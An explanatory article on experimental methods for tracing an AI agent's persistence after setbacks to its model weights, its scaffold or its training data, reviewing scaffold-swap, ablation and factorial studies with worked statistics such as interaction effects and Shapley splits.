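# Experiments that trace an AI agent's persistence to its model, its scaffold or its training data

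## Persistence and the parts of an agent that can produce it

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act. The program sends the model a text, carries out the command the model writes in reply, adds the result to the text and sends it again. Many agents that write software, search the web or operate computers show persistence, which here means continuing to act toward an outcome after a setback. Persistence can look like the pursuit of a goal even when it has a simpler cause. The program may call the model again whatever the model writes, the text may contain an instruction to carry on, or training may have left a habit of retrying whether or not a retry could help. Researchers tell these causes apart by changing one part of an agent, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the persistence remains.

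### A fixed end reached by varying means

The idea that persistence reveals a goal is much older than computers. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1918, with a preface from 1890), the psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going around it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it. A frog under an upturned jar of water swims up, meets the glass, and searches until it finds a way down and around the rim. James summed up the frog's case as "the fixed end, the varying means", and his criterion of mentality was that a creature pursues future ends and chooses the means to reach them.

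The filings and Romeo behave alike on an open path. Only a setback can show whether something moves for the sake of an end or follows a path that happens to lead there. The filings also persist in a sense, because they never stop pressing, but they have no second method. So the evidence lies mainly in what happens after the failure, and much less in how long the activity lasts.

James knew that the test could mislead. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, and if that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists inferred purpose from this, though a mechanism with a built-in second response would also pass the test. James left open whether they were right. In the next chapter he observed that an outsider who sees only behavior might be unable to tell automatic acts from voluntary ones, since both suit their ends.

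Later writers split the test into parts. In *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, a reprinted chapter from 1945, the marine biologist E. S. Russell (2018) listed separate marks of goal-directed activity: stopping when the goal is reached, persisting when it is not, varying the method, and reaching the same end by different routes. His example of persistence without variation was a pair of sparrows that rebuilt their nest in the same roof gutter each time someone cleared it away. *Mind Everywhere*, a recent framework for goal-directedness in biology, also separates persistence from diversity, which means having several ways to reach a goal.

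Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, took up a harder objection, that a ball in a bowl returns to the bottom after every push, yet few people would credit it with a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel answered that the ball, unlike a homing torpedo, has no internal parts that respond to one another and correct its course. His answer shifts the inquiry from behavior to the mechanism that produces it. Lee and McShea also warned that in the study of random walks, "persistence" means moving in the same direction as before. A bacterium swimming straight away from its food therefore scores high, even though it isn't persistent at all when measured against its goal.

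### One pass through the agent loop

The workings of an AI agent can be inspected, at least in outline. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works internally. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions, notes on permissions and the working directory, and the user's request. The model returns either a tool call, such as a shell command, or a final message. If it returns a tool call, the program runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again.

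The program around the model is the scaffold, and one request to the model, with a fixed context going in and one response coming out, is a model call. With $t$ numbering the calls, one pass through the loop runs as follows:

1. The scaffold builds the context $x_t = (I, h_t)$. Here $I$ stands for the instructions, including the task and tool descriptions, and $h_t$ for the history, the record of earlier actions and results that the scaffold shows the model.
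2. The model, whose weights are $\theta$, returns an action $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t)$, a draw from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible actions in that context.
3. The environment, in state $e_t$, executes the action and returns a result: $(o_t, e_{t+1}) = E(e_t, a_t)$.
4. The scaffold updates the history, $h_{t+1} = U(h_t, a_t, o_t)$. In the simplest case it appends the action and the result.
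5. A stopping rule $S$ reads the full state $s_{t+1}$ and either returns to step 1 or ends the episode.

*Harness Policy Distillation* (2026) distinguishes the context, which is all the model receives, from the full state, which also includes permissions, scheduling and the remaining budget. Two episodes can therefore give the model the same context when one has fifty calls left and the other has none, and only the episode with calls left could look persistent.

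Training data has its effect before the episode starts, by fixing the weights $\theta$, which then stay constant. Instructions and history enter at every call through the context $x_t$. Codex is an unusually clear example because its requests are stateless. Each request carries the whole conversation, and the model retains nothing between calls. Anything that keeps the agent working on its task must therefore act at each call, through the fixed weights and the context the scaffold assembles.

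Codex ends a turn when the model writes a message with no tool call. Another scaffold could respond to the same message with a prompt to continue, which would start another round.

Step 4 can also replace or rewrite the history instead of appending to it. When a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter one. The formal definition in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) has a component that rewrites the history after a failure, and another that blocks actions before they reach the environment. An experimenter who counts only executed actions will miss the blocked attempts.

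The context counts here as part of what the scaffold supplies, even though much of the history is the model's own earlier output. The reason is that an experimenter can delete or reword a failed command without changing $\theta$ once the scaffold has copied it into $x_{t+1}$. A drawback is that if the recorded command prompts a repeat, the repeat counts as an effect of context, even though the model wrote the command.

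Most of the literature calls the scaffold a "harness". Anthropic treats the words as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes confusion over both. Sources broadly agree that the harness handles the functions that matter for persistence. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) assigns to it what the model sees, how the agent recovers from failures and when execution may stop, and the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) places retries there too. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) also counts the sampling settings and even the choice of model as harness configuration. An experiment that compares model with scaffold has to keep the choice of model separate, but the sampling settings belong with the scaffold, which sets them.

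### Where the weights come from, and how an action comes out of them

Developers set $\theta$ in stages. The first and usually largest stage produces a base model by training a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on prompts paired with the responses developers want. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader or an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

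Any of these stages could plausibly teach persistence. For instance, fine-tuning examples may show agents recovering from errors, and if reinforcement learning rewards only finished tasks, an attempt that ends early gets no reward. Researchers can test whether training has this effect in a given model by comparing its checkpoints, the weights saved at successive stages of training.

At each call the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-probability of a whole action is the sum over its tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$:

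$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_j \log p_\theta(w_j \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})$$

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a log probability of about −0.69, and one of 0.05 to about −3.0. Researchers can use log probability to measure how likely a repeated command was at a particular call, even if the agent did something else. But Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that once a model has written out its reasoning, the probability of the action token rises to nearly 1 and is a poor measure of the agent's uncertainty. They instead counted how often each action occurred across repeated runs.

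Sampling temperature, $T$, controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the probability of drawing it is proportional to $\exp(z_i / T)$. Suppose that after a failure, at $T = 1$, a model gives the same command a probability of 0.6 and an alternative 0.4. If each command is a single token and the odds do not change as failures accumulate, the probability of five repeats in a row is $0.6^5$, about 8%. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the likelier command approaches 1, and the agent repeats it until something else intervenes. The weights are the same in both cases, so a setting in the scaffold can turn a model's mild tendency to repeat a command into a complete loop.

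A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. Reusing a seed reproduces the same random draws, and running many seeds shows how much of a result is luck. A control condition repeats the test without the factor under study. Arghal and colleagues tested an agent in grid mazes, placing a useless key on one of two equally short paths, and also ran the same grid with no key. The agent reached its goal in 71.4% of the runs with the key and 75.5% of those without. With about 100 pairs of runs, a gap that small could easily be chance. The control runs were needed to show that the key can't be the reason for most of the failures, since the agent failed nearly as often without it.

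### Continuing, repeating and switching

Suppose an agent needs a data file and the download fails. "It persisted" could describe several quite different records:

| What the agent does after the failed download | Continues? | Repeats the same action? | Switches means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the same command ten more times | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tries a mirror site, then looks for a cached copy | Yes | No | Yes |
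| Runs the command once more, then reports the failure and stops | For one step | Once | No |
| Alternates between two dead addresses | Yes | Yes, though never twice running | Once, then no |

The behavior in the second row is closest to that of James's frog, and the behavior in the top row is closest to that of the filings. A scaffold that automatically retries failed commands could produce the top-row behavior without calling the model again.

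Studies use different rules to count repetition. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models, measures the share of failed actions that exactly match, byte for byte, an action that had already failed in the same run. Under the standard harness, this rate was 31%. A second measure ignores spacing and the order of arguments, so trivial rewording still counts as repetition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts repetition only when an agent calls the same tool with identical arguments on three or more consecutive turns, which one anonymized model did in 28.9% of samples and another in 12.4%. That rule would miss an agent that alternates between two addresses. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) looks for longer cycles by counting any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in a trial, so it can detect repetition even when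 the agent changes its action at every step.

An agent that often repeats failed actions may also be quick to abandon a task. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated computer whose tools had meaningless names, so the agents had to learn by trial what each tool did. Each task allowed 100 steps, and an agent could also end the episode by command. In one condition, 15% of valid calls timed out at random. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 eventually retried 58.6% of the timed-out calls, yet across the scrambled conditions all its failures came from ending the episode early. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash retried only 18.7%, and all its failures came from running out of steps. GPT-5.4 would therefore rank well ahead of Gemini on retries but behind it on refusal to quit. The finding about Gemini's failures rests on fewer cases, since its completion rates imply about 27 failed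 episodes, against 96 for GPT-5.4.

Repetition was often the right response in that experiment, because a random timeout is not evidence that the command was wrong. In another condition, the tools swapped names between tasks, so repeating an old command could be a mistake. Toh and colleagues counted these stale calls separately. Experimenters cannot use a raw repeat rate to distinguish sensible retries from stuck ones unless they know what caused the failures.

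The scores also don't depend on the model alone. When the researchers added a persistent store of notes about the tools, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures that came from an exhausted budget fell from 49.3% to 17.1%. Part of that drop may come from a change in which episodes failed, because the notes also helped the model finish more episodes in most conditions. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the share barely changed, from 53.1% to 56.1%.

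### The 2025 goal-directedness tests

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure how fully language models apply themselves to a task. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later generations have replaced all of them, so the scores don't carry over to current agents, but the study's design and the warning that came with it are still useful.

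Their starting point was that success confuses willingness with ability. An agent that fails may not have tried hard, or may not have been able to do better. So they defined goal-directedness relative to capability:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{V_{\text{agent}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{able}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $V$ is an average score on the task. $V_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's score, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the score from random actions, and $V_{\text{able}}$ is the best score that any policy with the agent's level of capability could achieve. For example, if random choice builds towers averaging 15 cm, the model's skill at measuring would allow 18 cm, and the model actually builds 17 cm, then its goal-directedness is two thirds. This value does not depend on what a more skilled model could build.

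The 18 is difficult to find. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower using a tool that gave noisy measurements of the blocks. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated, 10,000 times, which blocks a model with those errors would pick. No model clearly reached full goal-directedness on this task, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. The researchers state that their formula assumes the small task draws out the model's full ability.

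That score concerns effort in general, while their Falling Tower task comes closer to persistence. The model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a preset height. The model then gets a message saying that strong winds caused the collapse and that it can stop or start over. In one published transcript, a GPT-4 model stopped after a fall at five blocks. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro started again after a fall at eleven and finished the tower. The task captures little besides continuing after a setback, because there is no other way to build the tower. The message is also part of the context, and its mention of wind could itself encourage a model to stop.

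In the Height Estimation task, the model may measure one block as often as it likes before submitting an answer, and its score is the number of measurements. Each extra measurement improves the estimate less than the one before. With independent noise of 10% of the block's height, averaging four measurements cuts the typical error to 5%, and reaching 2.5% takes sixteen. Nothing fails along the way, so the task measures sustained effort more than persistence in the strict sense. Each further measurement also requires the model to repeat the same output. Everitt and colleagues warned that a model can get stuck in a loop under such conditions, and that the test "doesn't distinguish between habitual and deliberate behavior". Because weaker models did get stuck, the mean number of measurements tracked goal-directedness much less clearly than the median, so the researchers reported medians.

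The researchers ran each task with 30 seeds for each combination of model and number of blocks, and dropped runs that had not finished within a reasonable limit, usually around 100 steps. That rule is sensible for a study of task performance, but a study of persistence would need those runs, which may include both the most persistent attempts and the least productive loops. They also described their models as non-scaffolded, but a program still had to append each result and call the model again, which is a minimal scaffold. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash in its instructions to "really go for it" raised its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it.

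*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured commitment in somewhat newer models, using a game where players fill nets and may abandon one goal for another. Commitment was measured by the indifference point, the value of abandoning at which a player is equally likely to stay or leave, which is zero for an optimal player. People tend to stay too long, and over 40 runs per model, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar bias and GPT-5 a stronger one. When GPT-5 switched, it picked the best alternative as efficiently as people did, but it switched too late and filled fewer nets on average.

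## Keeping the model and changing the scaffold

Putting the same model into a different scaffold is the most direct way to find out how much of an agent's persistence comes from the scaffold. If the agent reliably retries a failed download in one scaffold and gives up in the other, the difference cannot come from the model's weights. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and other records and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. A scaffold swap tests whether that is true of a particular agent.

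### How a scaffold swap works

1. Fix the model version. A company can update a hosted model without notice, so the safest choices are a dated snapshot or weights that the researchers run on their own server.
2. Give every scaffold the same tasks, starting files and tools.
3. Set the same limit on tokens and time, and record which runs reach it.
4. Score every run with the same program. For persistence, define in advance what counts as a setback, and record separately whether the agent continues, repeats the failed action or switches to another.
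5. Run each task several times in each scaffold and compare the results task by task.

In the terms of the agent loop, the swap leaves the weights $\theta$ and the environment $E$ alone. It changes how the scaffold builds the context, updates the history and decides when to stop. Let $P(m, s)$ be the share of runs in which model $m$ persists after a setback in scaffold $s$. The effect of the swap on that model is

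$$\Delta_{\text{scaffold}}(m) = P(m, s_2) - P(m, s_1)$$

The reverse experiment keeps one scaffold and changes the model:

$$\Delta_{\text{model}}(s) = P(m_2, s) - P(m_1, s)$$

Each formula has an argument that stays fixed, and the answer holds only for that model or that scaffold.

A small experiment can detect much more when scaffolds are compared task by task. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the 80 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench in several scaffolds. The model solved 36 tasks in O'Connor's own scaffold, SPELL, and 44 in mini-swe-agent, a simple open-source one. If the two sets of runs were unrelated, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. But the model solved 35 of the same tasks in both scaffolds, one only in SPELL and nine only in mini-swe-agent. If each of those ten tasks were equally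 likely to favor either scaffold, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be $2 \times (1 + 10)/2^{10}$, or about 0.02.

It is hard to give two scaffolds an equal budget. O'Connor matched the model, its reasoning effort and the time limit, yet GPT-5.4 used about 7 million tokens on Terminal-Bench in SPELL and 51 million in Codex, largely because SPELL lets the model prune its own history. A study of persistence should not force both scaffolds to use the same number of tokens, because longer effort is part of what it measures. Researchers can set the same token limit for both instead, but they then need to report which runs hit it, because they can't tell how long the agent would have continued in those runs.

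Swapping the whole scaffold also changes many things at once. The new scaffold may add a reminder to finish the task, shorten the history and change the stopping rule, so researchers can't tell from the result which of these affected the agent's persistence.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested each of five models with more than one scaffold: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions three times with each scaffold.

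In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop. Planner-Actor-Rater uses the same model in three roles, to write a plan, carry it out with tools, and judge whether the answer is good enough. Planner-then-executor has the model write a plan without tools, then puts the plan in a fresh prompt for the model to carry out.

Planner-Actor-Rater has two features that could affect persistence directly. The actor's instructions forbid repeating actions that failed, and a negative verdict from the rater makes the agent keep working. A model might therefore repeat less and continue longer in this scaffold than in ReAct, with no change in its weights. Starace did not test this, because the main outcome was whether the final answer was correct.

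Before collecting data, Starace preregistered a prediction that changing the scaffold would move accuracy by at least 10 percentage points for at least one model on Level 1. Haiku's accuracy differed by 23 points between scaffolds, which confirmed the prediction. The largest gap in the study was 28 points, for Opus on Level 2, with 56% accuracy in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater.

That 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a fault in the software that connects to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as wrong halves the gap to 14 points. Both treatments bias the comparison. The fault occurred when trimming had removed earlier web addresses from the context, so it probably affected longer runs more often, and long runs tend to be on harder questions. The gap without the fault probably lies between the two figures.

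The scaffolds also differed in their tools: ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. The tools may therefore account for part of the 28 points. Starace calls the comparison between the two planning scaffolds the clean one because they shared a tool set. On Level 2, Opus scored 84% in one and 82% in the other when faulty runs were left out, which is practically no difference. But on Level 1, Haiku scored 46% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 23% in planner-then-executor, even with faulty runs counted as wrong. So the scaffold can have a large effect when the tools are the same, though this result comes from a different model than the 28 points.

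The results gave less support to three other predictions. Starace expected the more capable models to depend less on their scaffold, but Opus gained more from the planning scaffolds on Level 2 than most of the other models did. The prediction that Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct on Level 2 held for the Anthropic models but not clearly for Gemini or GPT-5.5. The third prediction was that Planner-then-executor would help with questions that come with files, but the only result supporting it disappeared once Starace excluded the faulty runs.

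The behavioral records come closer to measuring persistence. Averaged over the five models on Level 2, an attempt made 22.0 tool calls in ReAct, 8.8 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 in planner-then-executor. Some of that difference may come from the browser, which can need several calls to do the work of one search. Starace also found that, among attempts with at least one tool error, 38% still ended in a correct answer in ReAct, 57% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% in planner-then-executor. ReAct therefore made the most calls but recovered least often. However, this recovery rate mixes persistence with ability, because an agent that worked for twenty more steps and got the answer wrong counts the same as one that gave up at once. Separating the two would require classifying what the agent did after each error.

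### One model and 35 releases of its scaffold

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the scaffold by testing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a command-line coding agent. They used the same Qwen model throughout, running it on their own server. They had each release try to fix the same 50 software bugs twice, for 3,500 runs in all.

The share of bugs fixed averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend, ranging from 23% to 39%. Activity changed much more. Average tool calls per task ranged from 6.9 to 14.3, and later releases used 18% more turns than early ones. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest.

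For example, two releases published a day apart both fixed 26% of the bugs, but tool calls per task rose from 7.28 to 10.59. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced the increase to two changes, one that rewrote the search tools and another that altered how the scaffold presents tool output to the model. Neither change was an instruction to try harder, but someone who watched only the agent's behavior might have thought that the model had become more persistent.

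The differences in success between individual releases are less certain. The two runs of a task agreed 87.7% of the time, and the disagreement alone implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for a release's average. Small differences between neighboring releases could easily be chance, although the full range across releases is somewhat wider than random variation between runs would usually produce.

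Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that unsuccessful runs made 12.95 tool calls on average, against 7.2 for successful ones. They suggest that the model gets stuck in fruitless cycles of editing, testing and reading on failing tasks. That is plausible, but an agent that tried something new each time would also make more calls on harder bugs, so the totals aren't enough to tell whether the agent was repeating an approach or switching to new ones. The share of tasks on which the agent produced any patch varied from 52% to 94% between releases. This share doesn't measure persistence either, because an agent can end without a patch by stopping early or by running out its ten minutes.

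### One scaffold and several models

O'Connor makes the reverse comparison with an unusual scaffold, SPELL, which has no fixed agent loop. The model's response is a program, and normally the next model call happens because that program requests it. This removes one way a scaffold can produce persistence by itself, though the model still learns from its instructions how to request another turn, and the software allows a limited number of attempts to recover from a faulty program.

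On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, O'Connor compared Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4, both at medium reasoning effort:

| Model | Average turns in failed runs | Average turns in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4 | 7.1 |

The models differ by 3 turns when they succeed and by 16.5 when they fail. We would expect this pattern if Opus were slower to give up, and O'Connor describes it as a difference in persistence. But O'Connor does not conclude that the extra turns helped, because the retained data don't show that they did.

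The difference also may not be one of persistence at all. The two models failed on different tasks, so the averages for failed runs cover different problems. The amount of work in a turn also varies. In the medium-effort runs on this benchmark, GPT-5.4 performed nearly three file or shell operations per turn, and a model that performed fewer would need more turns for the same work. Opus also used about twice as many tokens per task, but that isn't independent evidence, since every extra turn sends context to the model again.

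Neither model had any training in SPELL, so some of the turns that look like persistence at the task may have gone into repairing invalid programs. The averages also don't distinguish between Opus trying twenty different fixes and Opus running the same failing test twenty times.

The same design can compare a model at different stages of its training, provided the scaffold is simple enough for a base model to use. Any such experiment shows only how the models compare in the scaffold it used. Opus might persist longer than GPT-5.4 in SPELL, for example, but give up sooner in another scaffold.

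### When the scaffold's effect depends on the model

An interaction occurs when the effect of one component depends on which others are present. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Each entry is the share of runs in which an agent persists after a setback.

| Invented example | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 70% |
| Model B | 30% | 40% |

Moving from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2 adds 50 points for model A and 10 points for model B. The interaction is the difference between those effects:

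$$(40 - 30) - (70 - 20) = 10 - 50 = -40 \text{ points}$$

Comparing the models first gives the same interaction. Replacing A with B adds 10 points in scaffold 1 and removes 30 in scaffold 2, and $-30 - 10 = -40$. Because the interaction isn't zero, the effect of changing the scaffold depends on the model, and someone who tested only model B would think that the scaffold hardly mattered.

Now suppose that a company replaces model A in scaffold 1 with model B in scaffold 2. Persistence rises from 20% to 40%, a gain of 20 points. How much of that gain is due to the scaffold depends on the order in which one imagines the changes:

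| Order of the changes | Credit to the scaffold | Credit to the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold first, then model | +50 | −30 | +20 |
| Model first, then scaffold | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| Average of the two orders | +30 | −10 | +20 |

The bottom row is the Shapley split, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's winnings among its members. It averages each component's contribution over every possible order of adding the components. These averages always sum to the total.

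Even so, the Shapley split doesn't give a single figure for the scaffold's share of persistence. Dividing the scaffold's 30 points by the total of 20 gives 150%, with −50% for the model. Ignoring the signs gives the scaffold 75%. The scaffold accounts for 64% of the variation among the four entries, the model for 7% and the interaction for 29%. The split also assigns the scaffold 30 points, or 75%, of the 40-point drop from model A in scaffold 2 to model B in scaffold 1. All of these calculations are correct and use the same four numbers. Anyone reporting a share therefore needs to state which change it describes and how they treated the interaction.

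Interactions this strong do occur in real measurements of accuracy. In Starace's Level 2 results, the better scaffold depended on the model. Moving from Planner-Actor-Rater to planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's accuracy from 42.6% to 22.5% but raised Gemini's from 75.2% to 86.0%. Both scaffolds had the same tools, and removing the runs with the software fault makes Haiku's loss larger.

The answer also depends on which scaffolds and models a study includes. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks, usually in more than one scaffold. They predicted each score from its cost and benchmark, then added the identity of either the model or the scaffold. Scaffold identity explained more of the remaining variation than model identity did. If the leaderboard had used ten nearly identical scaffolds, model identity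 would have explained more. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that most of their comparisons use one general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and that the other scaffolds would have shown much larger gains over a baseline with no tools. They also found that on GAIA, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialized one raised some models' scores and lowered others.

### Testing every combination of five components

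Researchers often study a scaffold by ablation, which means removing one component and rerunning the test with everything else in place. This measures the component's effect in the full scaffold but not in a smaller one. A full factorial experiment tests every combination of components, which means $2^5 = 32$ combinations for five components that can each be on or off.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32. Each component was a block of text in the model's instructions:

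- Planning asked the model to plan its search before acting.
- Tool use described the available tools and how to call them.
- Memory asked it to keep track of facts found and subjects already searched.
- Structured reasoning set out a format for each step.
- Reflection asked after each result whether the agent was getting closer.

The main experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 100 HotpotQA questions that require facts from more than one article. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. Liu first ran every combination with one random seed, then repeated 16 of them with ten seeds.

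Over the ten seeds, the agent with tool use alone averaged 0.233 and the agent with all five components averaged 0.177 ($p = 0.023$). More components did help on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a single seed, the agent solved 22% of them with tool use alone, 24% with all five components, and 43% with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection.

With all 32 scores available, Liu could compute exact Shapley values. If $v(C)$ is the score of the agent with the set of components $C$, and $N$ is the full set of $n$ components, then the value of component $i$ is

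$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the gain from adding $i$ to a particular set, and the fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly that set comes before $i$. With two components, the formula reduces to the average gain over the two orders, as in the invented example.

| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
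|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Liu reports that tool use accounted for 70% of the scaffold's value on HotpotQA, measured as a share of the sum of the components' absolute values. Measured as a share of the net gain from all five components, which was about 0.163, the figure is 108%. The tool-use text also contained the command for submitting an answer, so agents without it scored badly partly because they had no proper way to answer.

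Liu tested how often a component's value depended on the others by comparing its effect in a smaller set of components with its effect in a larger set that contained the smaller one. In 183 of 325 comparisons (56%), the component helped more, or hurt less, in the larger set. That count by itself is weak evidence of interaction, because even if the components did not interact, random error would make a component look better in the larger set about half the time, and Liu's confidence interval of 43% to 66% includes 50%.

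Liu puts more weight on cases where the effect changed sign, which made up 18 of the 20 largest differences. Adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score by 0.068, while adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. But these are the most extreme of 325 comparisons from a single seed, so luck probably inflated them, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Repeats with ten seeds support that suspicion, since the loss of 0.068 shrank to 0.018 and the average for the four-component agent fell from 0.254 to 0.170.

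The opposite conclusion, that the components' effects mostly add up, also has less support than it appears to. A formula that gives each component a fixed effect explained 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores. Adding terms for pairs of components raised this only to 93.7% and worsened predictions for left-out combinations. Liu takes this to mean that the interference is mainly additive. However, a calculation from the published scores shows that whether an agent could use tools explains about 86% of the variance by itself. The formula fits well mostly because it captures this difference, so the fit doesn't show how the four smaller components affect one another.

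The results for reflection suggest more clearly that a component's effect depends on the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 with one seed and by 0.040 over ten ($p = 0.008$). The same addition raised the score of the 70B version of Llama by 0.072, though Liu ran that model with only one seed and in a compressed form. The scaffold's contents barely mattered for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.396 with tool use alone and 0.398 with all five components.

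None of these scores measures persistence, and the agents had little room to persist with at most four steps per question. The same design would work for a longer task if the score were replaced with the rate of repeating a failed action. Memory would be a natural component to examine, because a list of subjects already searched might discourage the model from searching for them again.

### What ten runs per cell cannot settle

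Factorial designs divide a fixed number of runs among many cells, and agent runs are expensive, so the cells are often small. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, studied agents that play the card game Slay the Spire 2, where a single run takes a median of about 80 minutes. Their scaffold rebuilds the context for each decision from separate layers, such as game rules, summaries of past games and a library of strategic advice, so an experimenter can remove one layer without disturbing the rest. They compared five versions, with ten games each, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro:

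| Version | Wins in ten games |
|---|---|
| Baseline without memory or advice | 3 |
| Fuller instructions, still without memory or advice | 4 |
| Fuller instructions and handwritten advice | 6 |
| Fuller instructions and advice written from templates | 6 |
| Fuller instructions, handwritten advice and past-game summaries | 6 |

The increase from three wins to six could be due to chance. If nine wins fall at random among twenty games, two groups of ten will split them at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for the underlying win rates run from 11% to 60% for the baseline and from 31% to 83% for the versions that won six. Together, the three versions with advice won 18 of 30 games and the two without won 7 of 20, but $p$ for that comparison is still about 0.15. Cheng and colleagues call the result directional and do not claim significance. If the true rates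 were 30% and 60%, an experiment would need about 42 games per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

Some questions would remain even with more games, because the five versions don't test every combination of components. No version had summaries of past games without the advice, so the equal scores can't show whether the summaries are useless or merely add nothing when the advice is included.

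Cheng and colleagues also gave two other models the advice and summaries from Gemini's games. Qwen 3.6 27B's average progress score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. These opposite changes suggest an interaction between scaffold and model, but each average comes from only five games, and each model's average without the added material falls within the interval for its score with it. Neither model won a game in either condition. The game continues until the character wins or dies, so neither wins nor progress scores measure willingness to continue.

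Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a simple difference, because an interaction combines the random error of four cells instead of two. In the invented table of models A and B, the interaction was −40 points, larger than most effects in this literature. With ten runs per cell, its standard error would be about 29 points, so the experiment could not reliably distinguish it from zero. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 40 runs per cell, or 160 in total.

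## Removing the instructions and reminders that keep an agent working

Many scaffolds contain an instruction to continue until the task is done. Some also send a re-prompt, an automatic message that starts another round of the agent loop when the agent stops. Researchers can remove only these parts instead of swapping the whole scaffold. If the agent then gives up sooner, that much of its persistence came from the scaffold.

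### The design of Unfinished-Bench

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, ran this experiment on 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They used an open-source scaffold called Hermes Agent. Their persistence condition made three additions:

1. Completion instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the user's request. Hermes Agent includes these by default, and one of them tells the model to keep working until the task is actually complete.
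2. A sentence at the end of the user's request, which begins "See this through to completion" and tells the agent not to leave the task unfinished.
3. Up to six re-prompts. Whenever the agent stops before meeting the goal, the scaffold tells it to re-read the user's request and keep going until it has finished.

The comparison condition had none of these, and the episode ended the first time the agent stopped.

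Some models don't accept system messages in the middle of a conversation, so Lee and colleagues sent the re-prompts as user messages. An agent could have mistaken these for the user insisting, or even granting permission. To prevent this, they began each re-prompt with a line marking it as automated and not from the user. The system prompt explained the marker in every run.

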